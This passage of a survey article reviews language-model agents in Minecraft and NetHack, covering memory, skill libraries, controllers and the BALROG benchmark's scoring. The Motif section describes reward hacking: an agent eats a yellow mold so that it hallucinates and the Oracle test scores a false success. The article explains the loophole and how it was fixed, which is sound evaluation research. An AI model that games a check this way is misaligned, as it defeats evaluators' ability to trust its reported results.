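| + feedback on each action | 20% | 5% |
| + written knowledge | 57.5% | 35% |
| + memory of successful plans | 95% | 67.5% |

The written knowledge included the depth at which diamonds are common, which saves a lot of digging. Adding memory then nearly doubled the success rate, but the test favoured memory because the agent could reuse plans from practising the same goals. The parts were also added in a fixed order, so the table can't show how much memory would have helped an agent without the wiki.

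Zhu and colleagues compare the 67.5% with VPT's 20%. But VPT had only the screen, mouse and keyboard, while their agent acted through scripts they had written, which could read the positions of surrounding blocks directly. The scripts weren't enough by themselves, since the agent scored only 5% without knowledge or memory. But because VPT had no such scripts, the comparison is between whole systems rather than planning methods.

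### Remembering what went wrong

JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 went back to trained controllers and added *multimodal memory*, which stores images along with text. JARVIS-1 stores what the agent saw together with the plan that worked, so it can look for a similar situation later. Optimus-1 keeps both a graph of knowledge about the game, such as which items are needed to get others, and a pool of summarised experiences that includes failures.

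*MineEvolve* (2026) compares both with DEPS and with a new agent, also called MineEvolve, whose memory is built mainly around repairing failures. All four used the same controller, STEVE-1, a descendant of VPT that follows short written instructions. After each subgoal, a component called the Monitor records whether it succeeded, what changed in the inventory, what type of failure occurred and how much progress the agent made. The progress score is

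p = a · V/(c + V) + b · I/(d + I) + g · G

Here V measures how widely the character's position varied, I is the size of the change in its inventory, and G is progress specific to the task, such as smelting. The weights are a, b and g, and c and d are small constants. Each fraction approaches 1 as movement or inventory change grows. If p stays below a threshold and the subgoal is unfinished, the Monitor marks the agent as stuck. The score can miss some failures, because a character that walks a long way in the wrong direction still gets credit for moving.

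In one example, the character keeps moving near a tree but collects no wood because a bank of dirt is in the way. The Monitor labels this a navigation failure with no gain in inventory. A language model then writes a *remedy*, which states when it applies and what to do, in this case to clear the obstructing block or take another route. The agent keeps the completed part of its plan and inserts "clear blocking dirt" before the next attempt at the tree. MineEvolve turns successful sequences into *skills* in a similar format. Before storing a remedy or skill, it checks that the controller could carry it out and that it doesn't contradict something more reliable. It also rejects vague advice such as "try again".

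The test used 70 tasks. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, the agents had these success rates:

| Agent | 28 easier tasks | 42 harder tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEVE-1 without a planner | 16.7% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| DEPS | 61.3% | 11.9% | 31.7% |
| JARVIS-1 | 72.4% | 25.1% | 44.0% |
| Optimus-1 | 75.3% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Optimus-2 (different controller) | 75.6% | 35.7% | 51.7% |
| MineEvolve | 77.0% | 40.2% | 54.9% |

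The harder tasks involve iron, redstone (Minecraft's version of electrical wiring), diamonds and armour. MineEvolve completed 60.1% of the iron tasks and 18.9% of the diamond tasks. The "easier" group includes gold tasks, of which MineEvolve completed 16.7%, so the label is a little misleading.

Changing the language model used as the planner made less difference than redesigning the system around it. MineEvolve's overall score ranged from 48.4% to 54.9% across five language models, and it beat DEPS by more than 20 points with each. It led Optimus-1 by 3 to 6 points and, with GLM-4.7 as the planner, led Optimus-2 by only 0.4 points. Such small leads are hard to judge because *MineEvolve* does not report the number of runs per task.

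The ablations on the harder tasks used another planner, Qwen3.5-Plus. The full system completed 37.1% of these tasks. The rate fell to 27.1% when the agent learned only whether each subgoal had succeeded. It was 30.0% when the agent wrote free-form reflections on what had happened, so reflections recovered less than a third of the loss. Remedies alone also worked better than skills alone in all four groups of harder tasks.

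Another experiment measured how much experience helped the agent. After the agent had played a set number of games, the researchers froze its store of skills and remedies and tested it on hard tasks it hadn't practised. It completed 25.1% of them with an empty store, 29.7% after 50 games and 35.0% after 400 games. By then the store held 143 skills and 191 remedies, but the agent retrieved only a few at a time, and the number of model calls per game hardly rose.

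Experience with easier tasks also transferred to diamonds. In a separate test on diamond tasks, an agent with an empty store had a success rate of 2.9%. Practising only on diamond tasks raised this to 13.9%, practising only on easier tasks to 16.4%, and an equal mixture to 17.6%. An agent that rarely gets near a diamond has few useful failures to learn from. (The two experiments don't line up exactly, since an empty store gave 9.0% on diamond tasks in the earlier one.)

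### Remembering what a cow is for

MineEvolve stores ways of doing things. *WISE* (Cheng and Chen, 2026) addresses the more basic problem of remembering where useful things are. Cheng and Chen argue that researchers have focused mostly on planners, although the controller often limits the agent's performance.

The starting point is MrSteve, which gives STEVE-1 a memory of what the agent saw, and where and when it saw it. MrSteve searches this memory by comparing stored images with the wording of the task. The search may miss a pond if the stored image shows only part of it, and nothing in the memory connects a cow with beef.

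WISE sends selected images to GPT-4o, which lists the things in view and what each can provide. An answer takes about 44 seconds, so the agent keeps playing in the meantime. WISE checks the answers against 1,534 facts from a Minecraft wiki, then adds them to a graph that links, for example, a cow at a certain place to beef. When the agent later needs beef, it follows the link back to the cow.

The graph also allows WISE to change the order of its tasks. Each waiting task gets a priority:

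0.3 × urgency + 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × (1 − distance)

Urgency runs from 1 for the first task in the queue to 0 for the last. Relevance is 1 if the agent remembers something that would help and 0 otherwise. Distance runs from 0 to 1 and is 1 if the agent knows of no suitable place. Suppose the queue is water, logs, beef, and the agent has seen a cow at a distance of 0.1 but no water or trees. Beef scores 0 + 0.5 + 0.18 = 0.68, water scores 0.3 and logs score 0.15, so the agent goes to the cow. If it also knew of a pond, water would score at least 0.8 and the agent would get water first.

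WISE also explores in a more orderly way. It chooses a large unexplored region, works along the edge of what it has seen, then fills in the gaps. In 10,000 game steps, a little over eight minutes, it covered 97% of a 128-by-128-block map. MrSteve covered 67% and STEVE-1 covered 19%.

Cheng and Chen used two main tests, each with 100 ten-minute games per agent. In the first, the agent had to collect a scarce resource, fetch another at least 100 blocks away, and return to where it had found the first. WISE succeeded in 62% of games, MrSteve in 32% and STEVE-1 in none. In the second, the agent had to get water, logs and beef in any order, and a cow appeared within 30 blocks of the agent after 25 seconds. WISE succeeded in 77% of games, MrSteve in 33% and STEVE-1 in none. WISE took 43% less time than MrSteve when it succeeded.

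For the second test, Cheng and Chen removed one part of WISE at a time. The success rate fell from 77% to 31% without the graph, to 45% with MrSteve's exploration method, and to 62% with a fixed task order. These drops total 93 percentage points, but WISE beat MrSteve by only 44, so they can't be read as separate contributions. The graph without the other two parts reached 42%. It needs good exploration to fill it, and the scheduler has little to act on without it. A version that kept GPT-4o's names for things but dropped the links to what they provide reached 56%, which suggests that recognising a cow and knowing what it provides both contribute to the graph's benefit.

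On a longer sequence of five tasks, WISE scored 56% and MrSteve scored 16%. However, all of the main task games used one fixed map, and the conveniently placed cow suits an agent built to seize opportunities. It is still unknown how much of WISE's advantage would remain in a newly generated world.

### Planning, memory and control

The table of results with GPT-5.5 shows that planning clearly helps. STEVE-1 alone completed 7.3% of the tasks, and adding DEPS's planner raised this to 31.7%. JARVIS-1, Optimus-1 and MineEvolve scored higher still, but the cause is harder to identify because each has its own planning method as well as its own memory. Tests that change only what one agent has stored are better evidence of the effect of memory. Stored experience added about 10 points for MineEvolve on unfamiliar hard tasks, and 32.5 points for Ghost in the Minecraft on a goal it had practised. Much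 of the difference between these gains may come from how closely the practice matched the test.

To see how much the controller matters, Wang, Cai and colleagues also ran DEPS in a text version of Minecraft that keeps only the recipes and mining rules. Success rose from 12.6% to 69.6% on the iron tasks and from 0.59% to 50% on the diamond task. They conclude that the controller caused most of the failures on hard tasks. That seems right if "controller" includes finding ore and surviving the trip, which the text version also removes. The planner still failed to get a diamond half the time in the text version, so a perfect controller would not have prevented every failure.

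These differences in control also prevent an overall ranking of the agents. In ten-minute games, Ghost in the Minecraft got diamonds over 100 times as often as DEPS, but its scripts could read the surrounding blocks, while DEPS's controller had to work from images. Voyager's results are measured in rounds of programming, which don't convert into minutes of play. Cheng and Chen left Voyager, JARVIS-1 and Ghost in the Minecraft out of their comparison because those agents can read information that a player would have to see. Their own agents aren't limited to images either, since they receive the character's exact coordinates. The JARVIS-1 and Optimus-1 scores in *MineEvolve* come from running both agents through its interface, so they can be compared within that table but may differ from what the original systems achieved.

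None of these evaluations required an agent to progress much beyond obtaining diamonds. Voyager did build a Nether portal, but people had to point out its mistakes because it couldn't see what it was building. The Gemini 4 Argon team later killed the dragon without a supplied curriculum.

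## Experiments on how language models act in NetHack

In Minecraft, DEPS succeeded much more often in a text version that removed the walking, digging and fighting. A model can evidently have a workable plan and still fail because of the actions it must use to carry it out. NetHack allows a cleaner test of this, because the game waits for the player and researchers can give the same model either single key presses or ready-made skills. If the model does much better with skills, some of its failures came from having to choose every key press.

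### NetPlay

*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen et al., 2024) introduced NetPlay, an early agent in which GPT-4 Turbo played NetHack by choosing from a list of skills. Before each choice, the model received a memory of recent events, limited to 500 tokens (a few hundred words), and a description of the level's rooms, objects and monsters, with the number of steps to each. It then wrote its reasoning and named a skill, such as "explore_level". The skill ran until it finished or an event such as low health interrupted it.

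Jeurissen and colleagues designed the skills around GPT-4's mistakes. The model struggled to explore a level when it could only specify where to walk, so they gave it the exploration routine from AutoAscend, the winner of the 2021 NetHack Challenge. It also tended to use "drink" with the name of a potion and "pickup" on items across the room, so they wrote versions of the commands that worked that way.

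To see what GPT-4 added to the skills, they wrote a simple bot that chose among skills using seven rules. It closes any open menu, fights nearby monsters, heals below 60% health, eats when hungry, picks up potions and food, and goes downstairs when there is nothing left to explore. Otherwise it explores. Every player in the comparison was a Valkyrie, one of the strongest starting characters.

| Player | Games | Mean score | Mean depth | Mean turns |
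|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetPlay, told to win | 20 | 285 | 2.60 | 1,292 |
| NetPlay with written advice | 10 | 405 | 2.00 | 2,627 |
| Seven-rule bot | 100 | 250 | 2.35 | 1,306 |
| AutoAscend | 100 | 11,342 | 4.01 | 21,170 |

NetPlay, which uses GPT-4, did barely better than a bot that follows seven rules, and Jeurissen and colleagues think a few tweaks would put the bot ahead. AutoAscend scored about 40 times as high as NetPlay.

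NetPlay's games most often ended because the model got stuck, not because its character died. The researchers stopped a game if the model made ten choices without any time passing in the game. For example, if a shopkeeper stood in its path, trying to walk forward brought up a prompt to confirm an attack. The model correctly declined, but then tried to walk forward again.

NetPlay survived about twice as long with the written advice, which included staying on the top two levels until the hero was stronger, eating only fresh corpses and not getting stuck behind peaceful characters. NetPlay didn't go deeper, which is unsurprising given the advice, and it often starved on the upper levels, as some of the Challenge bots had.

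Jeurissen and colleagues then built small levels with a single task and gave NetPlay five tries at each. They removed the word "NetHack" from the prompt so that the model would rely less on text about the game in its training data. In one level, a boulder blocked a corridor and the hero carried pickaxes or wands that could remove it. NetPlay succeeded once, and when it had only wands it kept calling the exploration skill and ignored the boulder. When the researchers added an instruction to remove any boulders in its way, it succeeded three times. When they also named the tools and explained how to use them, it succeeded all five times.

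Another task was to hit a statue with a wand. NetPlay succeeded only once because it usually stood on the statue's square and zapped itself. It succeeded all five times when told to stand next to the statue and aim at it.

Five tries is very few, but the two tasks suggest different reasons why specific instructions help. In the statue task, the model had the right goal but got a detail of the game wrong, whereas in the boulder task it hadn't recognised that the boulder was the problem. A model told to win the game has to work out both what matters at the moment and how to deal with it, thousands of times.

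### Key presses against skills

NetPlay always had skills, so its results can't show how GPT-4 would have played without them. In September 2026, Cupiał and colleagues compared play with and without skills, using CodeHack, their library of 78 skills.

They define a skill in terms of the history *h*, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. A skill ω has three parts:

- I(ω), the set of histories from which the skill may start
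- π(a | h), the probability that the skill takes primitive action *a* next, given the history
- β(h), the probability that the skill stops at that point

The definition uses the history because the agent can't see the full state of the game. In CodeHack, I(ω) contains every history, so the model may call any skill at any time, even one for throwing weapons when the hero has nothing to throw. β becomes 1 when the skill completes its task or an unexpected event interrupts it. A primitive action can be treated as a skill that always stops after one step.

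Fourteen models from the GPT, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families played NetHack with primitive actions only, with skills only and with both. None had been trained for the task. The observations and game settings were the same in all three arrangements. Each model played 64 games per arrangement, except GPT-5, which played 32 because of the cost. Progression is BALROG's score from 0 to 100 for how far an agent got.

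| Average over 14 models | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |
| Tokens per game | 6.72 million | 3.54 million | 1.74 million |

Using skills instead of primitive actions nearly tripled progression. It also cut the average cost per game by 86%, mainly because the agent called the language model about a fifth as often. GPT-5 accounted for most of the average cost, at $50.41 per game with primitive actions and $6.44 with skills, but the average for the other thirteen models also fell, from about $0.80 to about $0.14.

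Primitive actions also made differences between models harder to see. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.2-3B both rarely left the first level when they had to press individual keys. With skills, the 70B model reached level 3.09 on average and the 3B model reached level 1.78. Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, progressed further with skills (2.37%) than GPT-5 did without them (1.78%).

GPT-5 progressed furthest of the fourteen, reaching 4.64% with skills. The table shows how often it reached various points in the dungeon.

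| GPT-5 reached | Primitive actions | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 34% | 94% |
| Level 4 | 3% | 84% |
| Level 6 | 0% | 54% |
| Level 8 | 0% | 25% |
| Gnomish Mines | 3% | 47% |
| The Oracle | 0% | 6% |

The Oracle is a character who lives somewhere between levels 5 and 9. Even the better column describes only the opening of the game.

### Seven small tests

A full game mixes so many problems that it is hard to tell which ones the skills solve. Cupiał and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-5 in MiniHack, a tool for building small levels that follow NetHack's rules. They used seven tasks, including the corridor levels with three, five and ten rooms.

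In a fourth task, WoD-Hard, the hero must find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur guarding the stairs. The three Quest tasks combine several jobs. In the easy version, the hero must find an item that helps it cross a river of lava and survive a little fighting. The medium version adds a crowd of monsters in a narrow corridor, so the hero has to save the item for later. The hard version starts with a large maze, where the hero starves if it explores too slowly, and ends with the lava and a minotaur.

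Skills raised GPT-5's success rate on every task, by 55 percentage points on average. With skills, GPT-5 almost always succeeded on the corridor levels. Its success rate rose from 28% to 97% on WoD-Hard and from 0% to 25% on the hard Quest.

The Quest results need careful interpretation because Cupiał and colleagues added seven skills for MiniHack, all involving lava or levitation. An agent that can call "cross_lava_river" has much of the puzzle solved for it. The corridor levels require little except finding the way, so they are better evidence that key presses were the obstacle, although the exploration skill already contains a good search method.

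### When a skill is missing

Cupiał and colleagues also removed one family of skills at a time and had Gemma-4-31B play with the rest. Removing the exploration family hurt performance most. It includes the skills for using stairs, so agents restricted to skills could make little progress without it. Agents that could also press keys generally lost less, but this didn't always make up for the missing skills.

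CodeHack had no skill for dropping gold, which caused trouble when GPT-5 wandered into a vault carrying 650 pieces and a guard demanded that it drop them. GPT-5 called the exploration skill to no effect, opened and closed unrelated menus, and walked north and back. It eventually dropped the gold with primitive commands, followed the corridor out and resumed exploring with skills.

In another game, the ranged-combat skill reported that the hero had no suitable weapon. GPT-5 manually selected a javelin, threw it and killed a gas spore, a monster that explodes when it dies. GPT-5 then walked over and called a skill to pick up its weapons.

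These examples show why an agent might need both kinds of action, but an agent with both must also decide which to use. Cupiał and colleagues observed that GPT-5 sometimes switched too late or pressed keys aimlessly. On average, agents with both achieved 95% of the progression of agents with skills alone and cost 2.3 times as much.

### Training two small models

The models described so far relied on what they already knew. Cupiał and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B by reinforcement learning, using the change in the game's score as the reward. Both models output only an action, without writing out any reasoning.

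| Model and actions | Progression before | Progression after | Level before | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, primitive actions | 0.12% | 1.54% | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Llama, both | 0.90% | 3.37% | 1.48 | 4.80 |
| Llama, skills | 1.59% | 3.45% | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Qwen, primitive actions | 0.29% | 1.94% | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Qwen, both | 0.94% | 3.64% | 1.81 | 4.97 |
| Qwen, skills | 1.49% | 4.36% | 2.45 | 5.51 |

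Cupiał and colleagues emphasise that the average gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large with skills as with primitive actions. The gain in progression was only about 1.5 times as large. Progression also counts the hero's experience level, so the agents with primitive actions had probably learned to fight near the entrance without learning to go down. Both groups of agents trained for the same number of decisions, which favoured the agents with skills in one respect. A decision to use a skill can cover many moves, so those agents saw more of the game.

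The trained agents relied on a small part of the library, mostly to explore, go downstairs, fight, open doors and search for hidden ones. They also wrote far fewer invalid commands.

Results improved again when the models first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by Gemma-4-31B. After imitation and reinforcement learning, Qwen reached 5.25% with skills, slightly more than GPT-5 without this training, although GPT-5 still had the higher game score.

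### Motif and the Oracle

A language model can also help play NetHack without choosing actions. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used one as a judge and trained a separate neural network to play.

NetHack shows a short message on about 10% to 20% of screens, such as "You find a hidden door." The researchers collected messages from earlier games and showed Llama 2 about 500,000 pairs of them. For each pair, Llama 2 said which message suggested better play, or that it had no preference. They then trained a small network to give each message *m* a number *r(m)*, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 was

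e^r(m₁) / (e^r(m₁) + e^r(m₂))

A large difference between the two numbers therefore means a confident preference. The player received *r(m)* as a reward only if it was above a threshold, and the researchers divided the reward by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that game. Finding a second hidden door thus earned an eighth as much as finding the first. Without this division, the player got stuck trying to interact with objects it could not use.

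Motif's reward gives agents credit for steps that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, long before the game does. Agents trained only on this reward scored higher in the game than agents trained on the game score. They also killed the hero's pet less often, 33.4% of the time compared with 99.4% for agents trained on the score, even though killing it earns points.

In one test, the agent had to find the Oracle. It got 50 points for reaching her and nothing for getting close. No earlier method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations. When Klissarov and colleagues combined the 50-point reward with Motif's reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games.

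When the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first level. It survived there, often for thousands of turns, until it found a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made its character hallucinate. Hallucination in NetHack makes monsters look like other creatures, chosen at random. The agent then approached a monster without attacking and stayed nearby. If the monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

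*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the test checked only for the Oracle's symbol next to the hero, so the reward did not distinguish the real Oracle from an imagined one. The paper gives the success rate as 40%.

The test had seemed sound partly because earlier players didn't survive long enough, or explore widely enough, to discover the loophole created by eating a yellow mold. Motif exposed the flaw by making the player more capable. A test that has worked for years can therefore fail when a better agent arrives. The success rate alone won't reveal the failure, and in this case it looked like a breakthrough until somebody watched the games.

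Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, because the trick appeared only when they combined two rewards, neither of which had produced it alone. When they reworded the prompt to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning, the resulting player went down the dungeon to look for the Oracle. They also fixed the test by requiring the hero to stand next to her without hallucinating. The player still succeeded sometimes, but less often. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) kept the original task for completeness, with a warning about the loophole.

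### Choosing badly and choosing every step

Klissarov and colleagues also had a language model play directly, and it made no progress, though they did little to refine the prompts. Picking the better of two events is evidently much easier for a language model than producing the key presses that lead to it.

*MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to Motif, supports the same point more strongly. It used Motif's method to train five skills: exploring, going down, going up, trading with shopkeepers and using altars. For each task, a language model wrote a program that selected which skill to use and when, and the model made no further choices during the game. This agent reached the Gnomish Mines in 46% of games and the Oracle's level in 29%. A language model that chose every primitive action reached them in only 0.1% and 0% of games, though it may have known roughly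 where to go.

In the CodeHack results, GPT-5 failed to reach level 2 in 66% of games with primitive actions and 6% with skills, so skills removed about nine-tenths of those failures. For level 8, the failure rate fell only from 100% to 75%, a reduction of a quarter. By this rough estimate, having to choose every step seems to explain most failures at the very start of the game and a much smaller share further down.

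Even this probably overstates how much choosing every step hurts a model's play, because skills supply expertise as well as reducing the number of decisions. CodeHack's exploration skill, written by people who know the game, stores the map and avoids known traps, so calling it spares the model many choices it might have made badly. A fairer test would use skills that carry out long sequences of moves but contain no knowledge of how to play well, and none of these experiments did that.

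There is also direct evidence that language models make bad choices. NetPlay had skills but did little better than seven fixed rules. When Cupiał and colleagues trained Qwen to use the same 78 skills better, its progression rose from 1.49% to 4.36%, a larger gain than it got from receiving the skills. Some of that gain came from writing fewer invalid commands, but much of it must have come from calling more useful skills at the right time.

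Memory complicates the division further, since losing necessary information can make an agent choose badly. *PRO-LONG* (2026) reports that adding a log of past events to a basic coding agent significantly improved its play in NetHack, without giving it any new skills.

Cupiał and colleagues list several areas where agents with skills fail, including fine tactical control, rare knowledge of the game, managing supplies over a long time and strategic planning. Better skills might help with tactics, but a skill that handles the next twenty moves doesn't prevent an agent from running out of food or reaching Medusa without a mirror, because those problems usually result from decisions made much earlier. A language-model agent ascended in September 2026, so these problems can be overcome, but none of the agents in these experiments survived long enough to face most of them.

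## BALROG and other benchmarks that average many games

GPT-5's score of 4.64% in NetHack with ready-made skills uses a scale from BALROG. Paglieri and colleagues built this benchmark in 2024 because most tests of language-model agents at the time ended after a few dozen rounds of interaction, while many real tasks take far more. They gave six existing games a common interface, and a model's main result is its average score over the six. This average makes models easy to rank, but readers can learn little from it about how a model plays any one game, and NetHack contributes almost nothing to the average.

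### The six games

BabyAI is the easiest. The agent moves around a small grid of rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors, and carries out an instruction such as opening the yellow door.

In TextWorld, the agent types commands and reads descriptions of rooms, with no images. In one task it looks for a coin in a house of 40 rooms, where the shortest route takes 20 steps. In another it looks for treasure behind locked doors. In the third it has to find a recipe, gather the ingredients and cook them exactly as instructed, and it loses if, for example, it fries something that should be grilled.

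Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The agent collects wood, stone, coal and iron, makes tools next to a table or furnace, and must eat, drink, sleep and fight off zombies. The last of its 22 goals is to collect a diamond. Paglieri and colleagues preferred it to research versions of Minecraft partly because those need much more computing power.

In Baba Is AI, the rules of each puzzle are word blocks on the board. If three blocks in a row read "wall is stop", the agent can push one of them out of line and then walk through the walls. MiniHack has small NetHack levels, including mazes, fights in corridors and the Quest levels, which have a river of lava. It also includes Boxoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boulders onto four fountains and can make the puzzle unsolvable by pushing one into a corner. The sixth game is NetHack itself.

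| Game | Rough number of turns to finish | Time for a person to master it | Runs per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 10 | seconds | 25 on each of 5 tasks |
| TextWorld | 100 | minutes | 20 on each of 3 tasks |
| Crafter | 1,000 | hours | 10 |
| Baba Is AI | 100 | hours | 5 on each of 40 puzzles |
| MiniHack | 100 | hours | 5 on each task |
| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | years | 5 |

NetHack is the longest of these games and varies greatly from one dungeon to the next, yet it gets the fewest runs, probably because of cost. Paglieri and colleagues could afford to test o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, only on NetHack.

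All six games use the same loop as the NetHack example with the hungry hero, including the history of 16 observations. The TextWorld prompt also sets a limit of 80 steps and forbids restarting. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, says episodes in the other games run from dozens of steps in BabyAI to possibly thousands in NetHack.

The 2024 tests were zero-shot, so the models saw no examples of good play. Examples were too expensive to include because a single human game of NetHack can take more than 700,000 tokens. The prompt also asked only for the next action, so every model except o1-preview played without first writing out any reasoning.

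### How each game turns into a score

Every game gives a score from 0 to 100. In BabyAI, Baba Is AI and MiniHack, a run earns 100 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. TextWorld gives partial credit for subtasks.

Crafter's score is the percentage of its 22 goals that the agent achieves, so each goal is worth about 4.5 points. OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 33.1%, or about seven goals per game. Drinking from a lake counts as much as finding a diamond, and an agent can pick up several easy goals in its first few minutes.

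NetHack has a score of its own, but Paglieri and colleagues rejected it because people win with anything from a few hundred thousand points to several million. They turned to a large collection of human games instead, and noted how deep each player went, what experience level the hero reached (heroes gain these levels mainly by killing monsters), and whether the game ended in ascension. This gives two curves. For dungeon level *d*,

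f(d) = (human games that reached level d and ended in ascension) / (human games that reached level d)

and g(e) is the same fraction for experience level *e*. If *d* and *e* are the highest levels the agent reached, its progression is

100 × the larger of f(d) and g(e).

By definition, the starting levels are worth 0 and ascension is worth 100.

The best single run in the 2024 paper works as an example. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing with images, got to dungeon level 3 and experience level 4. Its average over five runs was 0.48%, and the standard error, which measures how uncertain an average is, was also 0.48. With scores that can't be negative, those two numbers are equal only when exactly one run scored anything. The other four runs must have scored zero, and the best one scored

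5 × 0.48% = 2.4%.

So about one in 40 of the human games that got this far, by the more favourable of the two measures, ended in ascension.

Any formula like this gives little credit for early progress, because a great many losing players also reach the first few levels. A player has to go to the bottom of the dungeon to win, so practically every game that ended in ascension passed through levels 3, 10 and 30. The numerator therefore hardly changes as *d* increases, and the score rises only because the denominator shrinks as other players die. Suppose that level 3 is worth 2.4% and that only a quarter of the human games that reached it went on to reach level 10. Then level 10 is worth four times as much, or 9.6%.

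The 2.4% score is not the agent's chance of winning. A person who has reached level 10 has usually picked up armour, a pet or an escape item, but an agent that runs down the stairs with its starting equipment gets the same credit and will probably die within minutes. Taking the larger of the two values makes this worse, because the agent can neglect the other one. The score also doesn't count the hero's possessions, such as the mirror or towel that a player needs for Medusa.

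The scale also weights winning very heavily. One ascension in five games would bring the average to at least 20%.

### The 2024 results

These are the text-only scores of three of the strongest models that Paglieri and colleagues tested on all six games.

| Game | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | 68.0% | 77.6% | 73.2% |
| TextWorld | 42.1% | 39.3% | 15.0% |
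| Crafter | 32.7% | 33.1% | 31.2% |
| Baba Is AI | 37.5% | 33.7% | 40.0% |
| MiniHack | 15.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% |
| NetHack | 0.58% | 0.37% | 0.35% |
| Average | 32.6% | 32.3% | 27.9% |

Each game has the same weight in the average. BabyAI, a game that people learn in seconds, accounts for 40% of GPT-4o's total, while NetHack accounts for 0.2%. If GPT-4o's NetHack score were ten times as high, its average would rise by about half a point, which is less than the standard error. Its average of 32% therefore mostly reflects short tasks and doesn't mean that it gets a third of the way through a long game.

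o1-preview had the best NetHack result, 1.57%, nearly three times Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Paglieri and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before acting helps, which fits the fact that the other models had no room to reason. But o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model listed in the results on the BALROG website, scored 0.36%, about the same as GPT-4o. Each model had only five runs, so none of these comparisons is very firm.

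Google's two Gemini models scored 0% on TextWorld because the company's interface kept blocking the game as "unsafe", although its content was harmless. These scores therefore don't measure the models' ability to play.

### Adding images

Paglieri and colleagues repeated the tests with a picture of the current situation added to the text. They report that GPT-4o's average fell from 32.3% to 22.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 21.0% to 25.8%. The averages with and without pictures aren't quite comparable, because TextWorld has no pictures and is left out of the second average. Almost all of Gemini's improvement comes from leaving out TextWorld, on which it had scored zero. The averages for the five games that have both versions are as follows.

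| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |

Models received the image in addition to the text, so they could have ignored it if they couldn't interpret it. Instead, it evidently confused GPT-4o and Llama. Claude improved with the image, which Paglieri and colleagues attribute partly to Claude's training in operating a computer from screenshots.

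BALROG also tested whether Crafter's plain tiles were hurting the models' scores. The game was redrawn with Minecraft's three-dimensional models and textures, which should look more familiar because the internet is full of Minecraft pictures. Six of the seven models did worse, and Claude's score fell from 37.3% to 25.5%. Most of the other drops were small enough to be chance with ten runs each, but there is no sign that familiar-looking pictures helped. These results are two years old, and later models play whole games from screenshots.

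### Knowing a rule and breaking it

Paglieri and colleagues found several kinds of failure in the recorded games. In TextWorld's search for the coin, agents returned to rooms they had already searched and missed whole parts of the house. An efficient player would follow each branch to its end and keep track of what was left. GPT-4o found the coin once in 20 tries. In NetHack fights, agents let monsters corner them. No model solved a Boxoban puzzle or completed a MiniHack Quest, where the agent has to realise that it can cross the lava with a wand of cold or a ring of levitation. In Crafter, agents could gather wood and fight but didn't learn to build a shelter for the night.

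The *knowing-doing gap*, as Paglieri and colleagues call it, is the failure that has attracted the most interest. Agents playing NetHack often ended the game shortly after starting by walking up the stairs on the first level and out of the dungeon. They also died from eating rotten food, and from overeating even when the prompt advised against it.

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, the researchers asked them five questions outside the game. They asked what happens if you eat rotten food, eat too much, or go up the stairs on level 1, and whether it is a good idea to make a monster invisible or pray to an angry god. They then compared the answers with what each model had done in play.

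When questioned, GPT-4o correctly answered that eating rotten food is dangerous and that taking the stairs out of the dungeon ends the game, but it did both while playing. Gemini 1.5 Flash also left the dungeon, but it had answered the question about the stairs incorrectly, so a lack of knowledge is enough to explain its mistake. The two failures look identical in the game, but they need different remedies. Telling Gemini the rule might have helped, whereas GPT-4o could already state it and still left.

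GPT-4o's mistake with the stairs is the clearer example of failing to apply a rule it can state. Whether a corpse is rotten depends on how long ago the monster died, and with a history of 16 observations the agent may no longer have had that information. The level the hero is on, however, is part of the current observation. The most likely explanation is that the model didn't consider the danger of the stairs. The questionnaire includes a question about them, but in play "up" is one command in a long list, and the model has to identify the danger without a prompt. NetPlay had similar trouble with the boulder in the corridor, and there too the model did much better once an instruction pointed to the problem.

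The questionnaire has only five questions, and in many cases a model never encountered the situation a question asked about during play. Paglieri and colleagues also don't count how often each mistake happened. The results are good evidence that the gap existed in 2024, but they don't show how many points models lost because of it.

### Higher scores since 2024

BALROG accepts entries for new models, which normally play zero-shot in the standard loop, and for "agentic strategies", which may change the prompting, memory or planning. On the leaderboard, Paglieri and colleagues mark which results they have reproduced and which entries have open code.

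Claude Opus 4.5 scored 6.96% on NetHack with an agent called BRAID, more than four times o1-preview's score and above the 4.64% GPT-5 reached with the CodeHack skills. Each score depends on both the model and the harness, and both differed across the three results, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from better models. Adding skills alone had more than doubled GPT-5's score.

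An average of 6.96% can also come from different patterns of results. Every run might have ended at a depth worth about 7%, or a few might have gone much deeper while the rest died near the entrance. An agent with the second pattern is closer to winning.

None of these scores is for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so they don't show how the models of autumn 2026 would perform in BALROG's standard loop.

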